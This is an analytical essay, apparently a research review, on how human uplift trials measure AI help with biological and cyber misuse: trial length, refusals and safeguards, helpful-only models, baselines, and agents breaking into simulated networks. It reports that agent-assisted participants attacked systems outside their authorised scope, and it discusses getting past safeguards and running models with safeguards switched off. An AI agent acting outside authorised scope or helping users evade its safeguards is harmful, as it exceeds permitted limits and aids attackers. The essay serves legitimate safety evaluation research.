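PhDs given GPT-4 got the research version, while students given GPT-4 got the standard one. The PhDs' accuracy rose more with GPT-4 than the students' did. Experts may make better use of a model, or the standard version's refusals may have held the students back. The trial can't separate these explanations because each group used only one version.

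OpenAI warned that public models might not help experts as much as the research version did. It listed its use of the research version among the possible reasons its conclusions differed from RAND's, along with sample size, scoring, shorter sessions and the use of individuals instead of teams. However, the research version lacked browsing and data analysis, which OpenAI had switched off for security reasons.

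Anthropic uses helpful-only models in its trials. Active Site's trial removed only some of the safeguards. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but the models still had their own training to refuse. Because the tasks were harmless, refusals probably made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse. This figure is self-reported, and a novice may not notice when a model has left something out. Participants could also switch models, so they could get around one model's refusal if another would answer.

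A trial with safeguards on estimates how much a protected product helps people who try about as hard as the participants did to get around the protection. A helpful-only trial estimates how much the same model would help someone who had already got past it. Neither gives the average uplift for real attackers, which also depends on how many of them get past the safeguards:

average uplift = p × (uplift without safeguards) + (1 − p) × (uplift with safeguards working)

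Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of people who get past its safeguards and 2 points to that of everyone else. If 5% of people get past them in two days, the average gain is 2.9 points. If 60% do so within six months, it is 12.8 points. A short trial with safeguards on could therefore greatly understate how much the model would help a patient attacker. Paid participants also have less reason than attackers to spend time getting past safeguards.

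Time can also help defenders. Anthropic pays outsiders to report weaknesses in its classifiers and says it can respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. An attacker might find a way in during the second month and lose it in the third, so p may not rise steadily. A helpful-only trial avoids guessing p, but its result is a ceiling for the protected product rather than a forecast.

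### Testing an earlier snapshot

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. An eight-week trial starting on 24 February would have ended two weeks after publication. Even a three-day trial takes longer once recruitment and grading are included. Anthropic therefore ran its human trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, which it chose using automated test scores and its staff's knowledge of how the snapshots differed.

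Anthropic argues that the earlier snapshot's risk-relevant capabilities were comparable to the released model's because the two performed comparably on automated tests. This is reasonable evidence, but some of those tests are poor at detecting differences that matter to users. On two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 working alone, and the older Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. Yet biologists using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical failures in their protocols than those using Opus 4.6. Two snapshots whose scores differ by only 0.02 or 0.03 could therefore still produce quite different results in a human trial. The Virology Capabilities Test separated the two models better, with Mythos Preview scoring 57.4% and Opus 4.6 scoring 48.3%.

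Readers can't check how close the snapshots were, because the card gives only the highest score from any snapshot on each automated test. It also means the automated results show the best of several versions, while the human results come from a single early one. Developers usually keep training a model to improve it, so an early snapshot is more likely to understate the final model's uplift than to overstate it.

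A better check would be to have the trial and final versions of Mythos Preview each do the participants' task alone. The number of critical failures varied little across the trial version's five solo runs, so ten runs of each version would usually detect a difference of a little over one failure. This wouldn't show how people would use the final version.

### New models in the middle of a trial

When the Active Site trial began in June 2025, participants in the model arm could use the Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation of models. Hong and colleagues added new models from the same three companies as they came out. They added GPT-5 on 7 August, in time for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in time for the last five. In his METR essay, Righetti counts four new frontier models launched during the trial.

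The tasks had opened at different times, so the newer model was available for different shares of them.

| Task | Days from opening to the deadline | Days with GPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53 | 15 | 28% |
| Molecular cloning | 44 | 15 | 34% |
| Virus production | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| RNA measurement | 23 | 15 | 65% |

Half the model arm had passed cell culture by about the end of July, a week before GPT-5 arrived. The results for that task therefore mostly reflect the older models, while people attempting RNA measurement had GPT-5 most of the time. RNA measurement also had the highest observed risk ratio, 1.58. The better model may be the reason, but with only 13 successes across both arms, chance is at least as good an explanation.

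Adding a better model late in a trial dilutes its measured effect. Suppose that in the earlier task, with its constant success rate of 0.001 per hour, the first model is useless. Its successor doubles the rate but is available only for the last 48 of the 156 hours. By the deadline, 14.4% of the control arm and 18.5% of the model arm would have succeeded, a risk ratio of 1.28. The ratio would have been 1 with the old model throughout and 1.86 with the new one. Someone who started the task the day after the trial ended would have the new model from the beginning, so 1.28 would be the wrong figure for them.

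Participants also take time to adopt new models. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, but only 11% ever used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. With so few users, that finding is weak evidence about Opus 4's effect, but the low uptake also limited how much the model could have changed the study's average. Even if Opus 4 had raised its users' accuracy by 10 percentage points, the average across all participants would have risen by only about 1 point.

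Researchers could avoid the problem by freezing the list of models at the start. They would know exactly what they had tested, but the trial would be less like a real project, because few attackers would ignore a better model for two months. If researchers add models, they should at least record who used which one and when. A stronger design would randomly assign half the model arm to get the new model immediately and keep the other half on the old ones. With the laboratory trial's 77 people, those two groups would be too small to detect much, but the design could work for written tasks.

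Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear, for cases where policymakers need constant evidence. Each wave would need its own control arm. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether better results came from a better model or from more able recruits.

### What the control arm can use

Anthropic measures biological and chemical uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. This avoids overlooking small increases that add up over successive models, which could happen if each model were compared only with the last one.

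The drawback of a 2023 baseline is that nobody is limited to 2023's tools any more. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete some task with those tools, 25% with today's internet and free chatbots, and 30% with a new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points against the 2023 baseline and 5 points against today's. The 20-point figure better measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, while the 5-point figure better measures what releasing this model would add. A developer could make the same model look alarming or harmless by choosing the baseline, so neither figure means much unless the baseline is reported with it.

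Researchers also can't really recreate the 2023 baseline. They can block AI tools with firewalls, as Hong and colleagues did, or tell participants to use a search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, as Zhang and colleagues did. But the remaining web includes papers published since 2023 and pages written with AI, and participants may have learned things from chatbots before the trial. An internet-only control arm in 2026 is therefore probably slightly more capable than the 2023 baseline it stands in for.

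Anthropic doesn't apply the fixed baseline consistently either. For the exercise in which biologists planned a catastrophic scenario, it said it would consider a strong plan notable only if the results were "distinguishable from prior model generations". By that standard, a result that matched an already dangerous predecessor's wouldn't be notable, even if both models far exceeded the tools of 2023.

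A control arm with today's ordinary internet, including AI summaries and free chatbots, would be closer to what an attacker would use without the model being tested. It would also be easier to run, because researchers wouldn't have to stop participants from using these tools. However, the baseline would differ between people, since some would use the free chatbots constantly and others hardly at all. It would also improve during a long trial, so a control participant in month six might have better free tools than a model-arm participant had in month one.

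Some researchers don't include an arm without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on AI research rather than misuse, randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

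This design suits people who now use AI every day and might work unnaturally without it. It also gives results in units of time, which helps when thinking about longer projects. But it brings back the boiling-frog problem, because if three generations of models each made the work 1.8 times as fast, together they would make it nearly six times as fast.

### Reopening the cloning results

The choice of model matters most for the disappointing result of the laboratory trial. Molecular cloning was the task where the model arm did slightly worse than the control arm. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis in which Rodriguez and colleagues used the trial's records and chat transcripts to find where people in the model arm went wrong.

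They focused on a decision participants had to make before starting the laboratory work. Participants had to pick the pieces from a supplied set of DNA that would make the two required products, then choose a suitable method for joining them. This step needed no manual skill, but nobody could succeed without getting it right. A good model should have been able to help, and the participants' notebooks showed what each person had used.

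In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make both products. This made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

Many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. The original coding counted these requests as correct even if the person then used the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues instead coded what each person used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended.

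| Stage | People in the model arm | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the correct pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both products | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the laboratory step, so the success rate there could be as high as 41%. On the old coding, four people failed because of a wrong choice and 44 failed later. On the new coding, 31 failed after choosing the wrong pieces or method, and 17 failed despite choosing correctly. (The other 17 never requested materials.)

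Rodriguez and colleagues say "as high as" because some of the 31 might have failed in the laboratory even if they had chosen correctly. Those who did choose correctly may have been more skilled or careful, which would have helped them there too. The estimate also comes from only 29 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Ten people in the model arm reached the cloning milestone but never finished the task, which also suggests that many participants could do the bench work. To reach the milestone, they had to make at least one of the two products almost correctly. Poor manual skill was therefore probably not the only reason they failed, although some may have needed more practice or time.

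Rough calculations suggest that correct advice could have moved the model arm from behind the control arm to ahead of it, even if no one had become better at laboratory work. If all 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, the model arm would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, against 18% in the control arm, and the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75. If those 31 people had succeeded at half that rate, the ratio would have been about 1.3.

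Rodriguez and colleagues also examined how newer models handle the same decision. Models from 2026 recommended the correct pieces and method, which mid-2025 models had gotten wrong. The newer models also handled low-quality prompts much better, which matters because novices often don't know which details to include in a question. Novices might therefore now get, without any training, part of the benefit that participants failed to get in 2025.

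### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Before the reanalysis, some people took the trial as confirmation that "tacit knowledge" protects against misuse. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If novices mainly lack this, better text from a better model will help them only a little. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by the Los Alamos researchers, likewise describes skill rather than knowledge as often the main barrier for untrained people. Other people argued instead that the mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

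Hong and colleagues had considered both views possible, and they added an explanation based on the users. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success in both arms to difficult tasks, limited time and inexperienced participants.

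Jia and colleagues argue in their essay on tacit knowledge that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Their estimates are roughly as follows.

| Skill | Time for a novice to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
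| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These figures are estimates based on the judgement of SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They help explain why trial length matters to this dispute. Eight weeks is long enough to learn basic techniques, but possibly too short to become reliable at running a whole protocol. An attacker with six months would have a better chance of learning the skills that take weeks to months, with or without a model, but would still not have enough time for those in the last two rows. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, a lack of hands-on skill is more likely to delay a patient novice than to stop one.

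The trial offers some support for this. More than half of the control arm learned to keep cells healthy with no teacher and no AI. But 17 people chose correctly in the cloning task and still failed, so better advice on that decision wouldn't have been enough for everyone. The low success rates in virus production are harder to interpret because participants had to select one of the materials themselves, so these failures may not have been manual errors.

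For cloning, the most plausible reading is that bad advice and lack of skill both mattered, and that the original coding attributed too much of the failure to lack of skill. That conclusion may not apply to the other tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues picked a step on which they expected models to be especially useful, and a model's advice may matter much less for learning to handle cells. SecureBio produced both the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both, so they aren't independent assessments.

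The breakdown covers only the model arm, so it doesn't show whether the models made people's choices worse than a search engine would have. Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relied on coding that turned out to be too generous. To compare the arms properly, researchers would need to apply the stricter coding to the control arm's notebooks as well.

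The biggest gap in the evidence is that no new group of novices has used the 2026 models' correct advice in a laboratory. To benefit, a participant would have to ask about the decision, give the model enough information, believe the answer and carry it out, and could fail at any of these steps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone.

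Newer models still make mistakes on harder decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether models could choose the next experiment in 20 situations from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The researchers scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. A laboratory's decision isn't always the only sensible one, so a perfect score may be an unreasonable standard.

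Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge, but a novice, unlike an expert, usually can't supply such a hint. The cloning decision had a definite answer that could be worked out from the information supplied, whereas deciding what to do after an unexpected failure is more like choosing the next experiment. Models may therefore have fixed the error that Rodriguez and colleagues studied while still leaving novices stuck later in a project.

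A new trial could test the two explanations by adding a third arm that gets no AI but receives the correct pieces and method from an expert. This arm should do much better than the ordinary control arm if bad choices were the main problem, but only slightly better if manual skill was. An arm with current models would show how much of the expert's benefit a novice can get from AI. Detecting a rise in cloning success from 18% to 32% with 80% power would take about 150 people in each arm, nearly twice as many as Active Site had.

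## Time and access limits in cyber trials

A wrong choice in the cloning task could set a participant back by weeks, but someone trying to break into a test computer usually learns within seconds whether an attempt worked and can try again at once. They can also run several attempts in parallel and leave an agent working overnight. In the earlier example, each four-week laboratory attempt had a 5% chance of success, so six attempts gave a 26% chance of succeeding within six months. If a hacking attempt has the same 5% chance and takes ten minutes, a person can make 48 attempts in eight hours, with a 91% chance of at least one success. Ten agents working in parallel could make those 48 attempts in under an hour.

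Fast feedback helps both arms of a trial, but it probably helps the model arm more because it lets even a novice quickly discard the model's wrong answers.

Contact hours are also a poorer measure of work when people use agents. A person working full time works 1,040 hours over six months, but an agent can run day and night for about 4,370 hours in that time, and an attacker can run more than one at once.

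Real intrusions can take weeks because an attacker may have to wait for an opportunity or move slowly to avoid detection. Trials mostly leave out these delays, so their time limits apply to the fastest part of the work.

### From one hour to eight

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early human study of hacking, now mainly of historical interest. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs outside security. They attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without an AI model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B in a chat window.

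With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts with the model completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

Because the hour with the model always came second, participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would exaggerate uplift. Other problems had the opposite effect. Some sessions may have run into participants' scheduled meetings, and some people hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. In one example from Wan and colleagues, an answer took 37 seconds to generate. Waiting for 20 such answers would have taken more than 12 minutes, a fifth of the hour. Randomizing the order of the two hours would have balanced the practice effect but would not have addressed the waiting.

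The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later commissioned a much larger trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants were randomly given access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and participants had eight hours for the challenges. The effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest of three attacks, completion rates were higher with model access, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the two harder attacks, so the results on those attacks could not show much uplift.

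Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the models gave them enough skill or motivation to keep going. An eight-hour trial can show that someone got started, but not what they would do over the next month.

Refusals also used up time. Half of the people with AI access got at least one, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. If a refusal only delays the user, it lowers measured uplift much more in an eight-hour trial than in a six-month project.

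Four weeks after the trial was published, a RAND follow-up changed how to interpret it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it used simple prompts that required no real hacking knowledge, and occasionally dealt with a frozen process.

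More hours with the 2025 chatbots might have helped some participants, but the eight-hour limit hardly mattered with a newer model in a different kind of software. RAND changed the model and the software together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

### Eight hours with an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a controlled trial that gave people an agent for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience, matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to the model arm and the other to the control arm. Matching makes a small trial more precise because it stops one arm from getting most of the experts by luck.

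Each participant had eight hours and an identical copy of a simulated company network. The network had an outer zone that was reachable from outside and three internal zones that participants could reach only by breaking in further. Participants started with one address and were told which systems they could test. The model arm could use only Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The control arm could not use any language model.

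Experts checked every reported weakness against the recorded evidence and scored it from one point for minor information to eight for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the same agent once by itself, with the same testing budget.

| | Control arm | Model arm | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | |
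| Mean number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | No |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about four in 10,000. For reaching the internal network, the risk ratio is 4.3 and the risk difference is 50 percentage points. The 95% interval for the risk ratio, calculated without accounting for the matching, is roughly 1.5 to 13, so the model clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

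Scores depended on what people wrote in their reports, and everyone in the model arm used the model to help write theirs. This could have inflated the difference in mean scores, because an attacker has no need to write up minor weaknesses. But it can't explain most of the difference, since serious weaknesses, worth five or eight points each, accounted for 78% of it.

Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Their participants therefore lost little time to refusals like those that half of the AI users in RAND's study encountered.

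The model greatly raised the typical participant's score, but the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without a model. That person alone raised the control arm's mean from about 20 to 26.75. Since one person did so well on this network in eight hours without AI, some of the others in the control arm might have caught up with more time. Yu and colleagues didn't report how scores changed during the eight hours or test a second deadline.

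#### What the people added

The agent alone outscored the average participant in both arms but did not get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models together can go further than either can alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because an agent with the model arm's 65% chance of getting in would still fail 35% of the time.

The records are more convincing evidence that people mattered. The agent kept working on one application in the outer zone and found many weaknesses but no way in. One participant's agent began with the same application, but when progress stalled, the participant redirected it to another and got through. A second participant continued despite the model's assessment that it had tried every route, and also got in. A third accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

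These decisions were partly about how to spend scarce time. An agent with a week instead of eight hours might have exhausted the first application and moved to the second unaided, so the human contribution could shrink as the time limit increases. But 12 of the 13 people who got in with the model used the same entry point, while two of the three successful control participants used a different route that nobody in the model arm managed. More time with the same model might only have produced more attempts at the same entry point.

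#### Half a billion tokens

Participants in the model arm used between 44 million and 1.5 billion tokens, with a median of 469 million. That median is more than 300 times the total for the heaviest user in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Much of an agent's token count is probably text that the software resends to the model at every step, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in useful work. The tokens cost only about 5% of participants' pay, which was roughly $150 each.

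People who used more tokens tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). Score correlated more strongly with the number of times a person intervened, at 0.70. As in the laboratory trial, neither correlation shows that more use would have raised anyone's score, because people who get further into a network have more for an agent to do.

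Two participants each used about 500 million tokens, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used three times as many tokens as the participant who scored 135. Perhaps some people can make up for paying less attention by using more computing, although three cases are too few to establish this.

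### Longer windows, weaker evidence

No randomised cyber trial described here gave people more than eight hours. Hacking competitions sometimes run for days, but teams choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour competition in which 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. Separate research by the competition's host, Hack The Box, found that AI made teams faster, with the largest gain among the strongest operators (*The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*).

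The two findings are compatible, because AI can only speed up a strong team that would have solved nearly everything without it, but it can help a weak team solve more challenges. However, the teams that chose AI may have differed from the others in skill or commitment, and Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, so neither result is as informative as a randomised trial.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a much longer study of one person. Schachner, then a computer science undergraduate, spent almost a year learning to hack with an open-source agent. She had about six years of experience running computer systems but none in penetration testing. After practising on easier challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same competition.

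| Challenge | Novice with the agent | Mean of survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 hours, 19 attempts | 1.8 hours, 4.4 attempts |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 0.8 hours, 1.7 attempts |
| Nokia | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 2.3 hours, 2.7 attempts |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 hours, 10 attempts | 7.7 hours, 5 attempts |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 hours, 20 attempts | 3.3 hours, 2.3 attempts |

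She solved four of the five, typically by making many quick attempts. With only eight hours for the whole set, she could have solved at most three. In one-hour stages like Meta's, she could just barely have solved two.

The long window also allowed for learning that a one-day trial would miss. She began with little idea of how to approach a challenge, and said that by the end she could do beginner-level tasks independently, though she might still need help with advanced techniques. She also described checking the agent's suggestions and rewriting prompts when the advice was too generic, habits that an attacker with a year could also acquire.

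However, the study can't show that the agent caused any of this. Nobody knows how well she would have done after a year of practice with textbooks and videos. She was both the participant and an author, and her technical background was unusual for a novice. The comparison group was weak too. Its members volunteered and reported their own times, most had used AI in their work, and only four answered about each of the two hardest challenges. Schachner and Wachter sensibly didn't run significance tests on a single case.

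A long trial period also doesn't guarantee many hours of work. The five competition challenges took her 23 hours in total, less than three of Yu and colleagues' eight-hour sessions. She mostly used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, so she had a year to learn but got little of the benefit of newer models.

### When agents do most of the work

Developers' own cyber tests often have no human control arm. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists uplift studies among Amazon's methods, but the cyberattack tests it describes are automated or done by internal security teams, with no comparison group. A later Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), gives a "performance uplift" of 7.5% on a set of hacking challenges, but this measures only the new model's gain over an older one.

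Limits also affect tests without human participants, such as AISI's extensive tests of agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that raising the token allowance from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular skill to get this gain. Even the larger allowance was less than a quarter of what the median participant used in Yu and colleagues' trial, although token counts from different models and software aren't strictly comparable.

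Such limits used to matter less. AISI reports that until late 2025, many models soon stopped making progress, so a larger budget mostly just cost more. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Yet many tests still have tight caps. *RangeFactory* (2026), for example, allowed each agent one run per network, with at most 300 turns and one hour. The best model failed on nearly half the networks even when the researchers supplied the most detailed information. The cap may have caused some of those failures.

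Results also depend on which snapshot of a model is tested. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete a cyber range called Cooling Tower, but a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Agents have since gone much further. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with no human help. The range had stronger security controls than earlier ones, and its builders hadn't deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

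When an agent can complete a task every time, a human trial mostly measures whether participants can install the agent and tell it what to do. If the agent instead succeeds in 60% of runs, and 90% of novices can install and instruct it, about 54% of novices will succeed after one run each. An automated test measures the agent's success rate far more cheaply than a human trial does, and a short usability study could measure how many novices can use the agent. Sperisen and colleagues think that setting up Claude Code may still daunt some non-technical people, but that setup is quickly getting easier, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it.

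Human trials are still useful where people change the outcome. In Yu and colleagues' survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 60 mainly gave an agent a whole goal and supervised it, and 46 of those 60 still had to intervene. Only about 9% of AI users relied mainly on a chat window, so a trial that allows only chat now tests an unusual way of working. Nearly all respondents were in mainland China, and habits may differ elsewhere.

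Agents can also compete with professionals on real networks. *Comparing AI agents to cybersecurity professionals in real-world penetration testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system beat nine of the ten professionals, while existing agent software did worse than most of the professionals. A person who can build or obtain better agent software may therefore get much more from a model than a trial with one standard agent would suggest.

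For studying misuse, the most useful human trials would now measure what a person adds to what a capable agent can do alone. A trial that compares a chatbot with a search engine can show little uplift even when anyone with an agent could complete the task, as happened with RAND's harder challenges.

### What eight hours leaves out

Eight hours is short even for a simulated attack. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete its 32-step attack on a small corporate network. That exercise starts after the attacker has gained a foothold, so it omits choosing a target and getting in. An eight-hour trial of the same task would measure how much of the attack people completed, but not whether they could complete all of it given more time.

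The absence of defenders is probably a bigger omission. AISI notes that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a model could fail and try again without consequence. GPT-5.5 solved the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, so five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, defenders might respond to the first failure by blocking the attacker or fixing the weakness, which could prevent the other four attempts.

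Models could make attackers easier to detect. In Yu and colleagues' trial, participants with the model made 505 attempts against systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 in the control arm, although four people made most of the 505. An attacker doesn't care about authorisation, but indiscriminate activity is easier to notice. If users of agents were more likely to get caught, a trial without defenders would overstate uplift. However, a patient attacker could easily slow an agent down, whereas working slowly by hand would be much more tedious.

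Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI also helps defenders, and tests of attackers alone don't measure that help. They recommend exercises with active defenders, which would cost more and produce results that depend on the defenders' skill. Those exercises would also need longer time limits, because defenders can't respond to an intrusion that ends before they notice it.

An eight-hour session also can't capture what a novice could gain by waiting for a new agent. RAND's human trial ended in January 2026. A novice who got stuck on its harder challenges that month could have stopped work until April, then finished them in under an hour with an agent released since the trial.

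## Estimating the effect of longer or freer use

The longest uplift trial so far ran for eight weeks, so any figure for a six-month project is an estimate. Researchers can make such an estimate by extending a success curve past the trial's deadline, multiplying estimates for separate steps, replaying recorded decisions with newer models, or asking forecasters. They can also test people under more favorable conditions than most attackers have and treat the result as an upper bound.

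### Extending a success curve

To extend a curve, researchers need to know when each participant succeeded or left. They choose a shape, such as one with a constant chance of success per day, fit it to each arm and read off its height at six months. This assumes that the same pattern would have continued after the deadline.

In the Active Site laboratory trial, five of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) had finished all three core tasks by day 53. Suppose the control arm had kept to the same weekly timetable for six months, or 182 days.

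| Assumed shape of the curve | Success by day 53 | Success by day 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else ever succeeds | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Constant chance of success | 6.6% | 21% |
| Three equal stages in a row | 6.6% | 61% |

The estimate depends far more on the shape of the curve than on the data. The results of Hong and colleagues imply that the five people finished on about day 37 on average. That is close to the day 38 predicted by the three-stage curve, and later than the day 26 expected if the chance of success were constant. But virus production didn't open until about day 14, which would have made the successes late whatever the shape of the curve, and five people are too few to show which shape is right.

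Cell culture had many more successes, and a constant daily chance of success seems to fit the data well. Curves drawn through the points where half of each arm had succeeded, day 45 without models and day 31 with them, give success rates of 56% and 69% at day 53, almost exactly what happened. By six months the curves reach 94% and 98%, so the risk ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.05. However, they give restricted mean times to success of 36 and 31 days, while the actual times were 39 and 33. People started succeeding later than the curves predict, probably because three rounds of cell growth take a minimum amount of time. That error hardly changes the six-month forecast. The forecast would change a lot if some people would never succeed, and eight weeks of data can't rule that out.

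Converting the curve from days to hours worked also introduces error. Participants worked 20 hours a week, and someone working 40 would get through the reading and bench work faster, but their cells would grow no faster. This person would therefore progress faster than a curve in days predicts but slower than a curve in hours predicts.

The method is most reliable when most people have already succeeded, so it works best for the easy tasks, which matter least for misuse.

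### Multiplying estimates for separate steps

Chaining needs a success rate for each step of a project, with and without the model. Researchers multiply the rates in each arm and compare the products. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial was that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a project had five independent steps, novices rarely succeeded at any of them, and the same ratio held for each, the ratio for the whole project would be:

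central estimate: 1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8

lower end: 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.2

upper end: 2.62⁵ ≈ 123

The effect per task is modest and uncertain, and the resulting estimates of the change in the chance of finishing range from a drop of nearly 80% to a 123-fold increase.

This relies on strong assumptions. A ratio of 1.42 can't hold when success is already common, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The next table applies the ratio to five equally hard steps and caps success on each step at 100%.

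| Success at each step without the model | Whole project without | Whole project with | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.006% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 18% | 5.8 |
| 80% | 33% | 100% | 3.1 |

The last row is a generous estimate of the model's effect, since it assumes every step is certain to succeed. The first row shows that a ratio of 5.8 can reflect a small absolute increase, in this case about five more successes per 100,000 attempts.

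Assuming that the tasks are independent is an even bigger problem. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each task. That is true only if each chance after the first is for people who passed the earlier tasks. Multiplying the tasks' overall success rates gives a poor estimate even for the trial they came from.

| | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio |
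|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the three tasks' success rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
| People who completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The product is several times too low because the same able people tended to succeed at everything. It also gets the direction of the difference wrong, although the observed direction could be due to chance. In a real project, other factors would also affect success at several steps, such as the attacker's patience, the quality of the equipment and the model's recurring mistakes.

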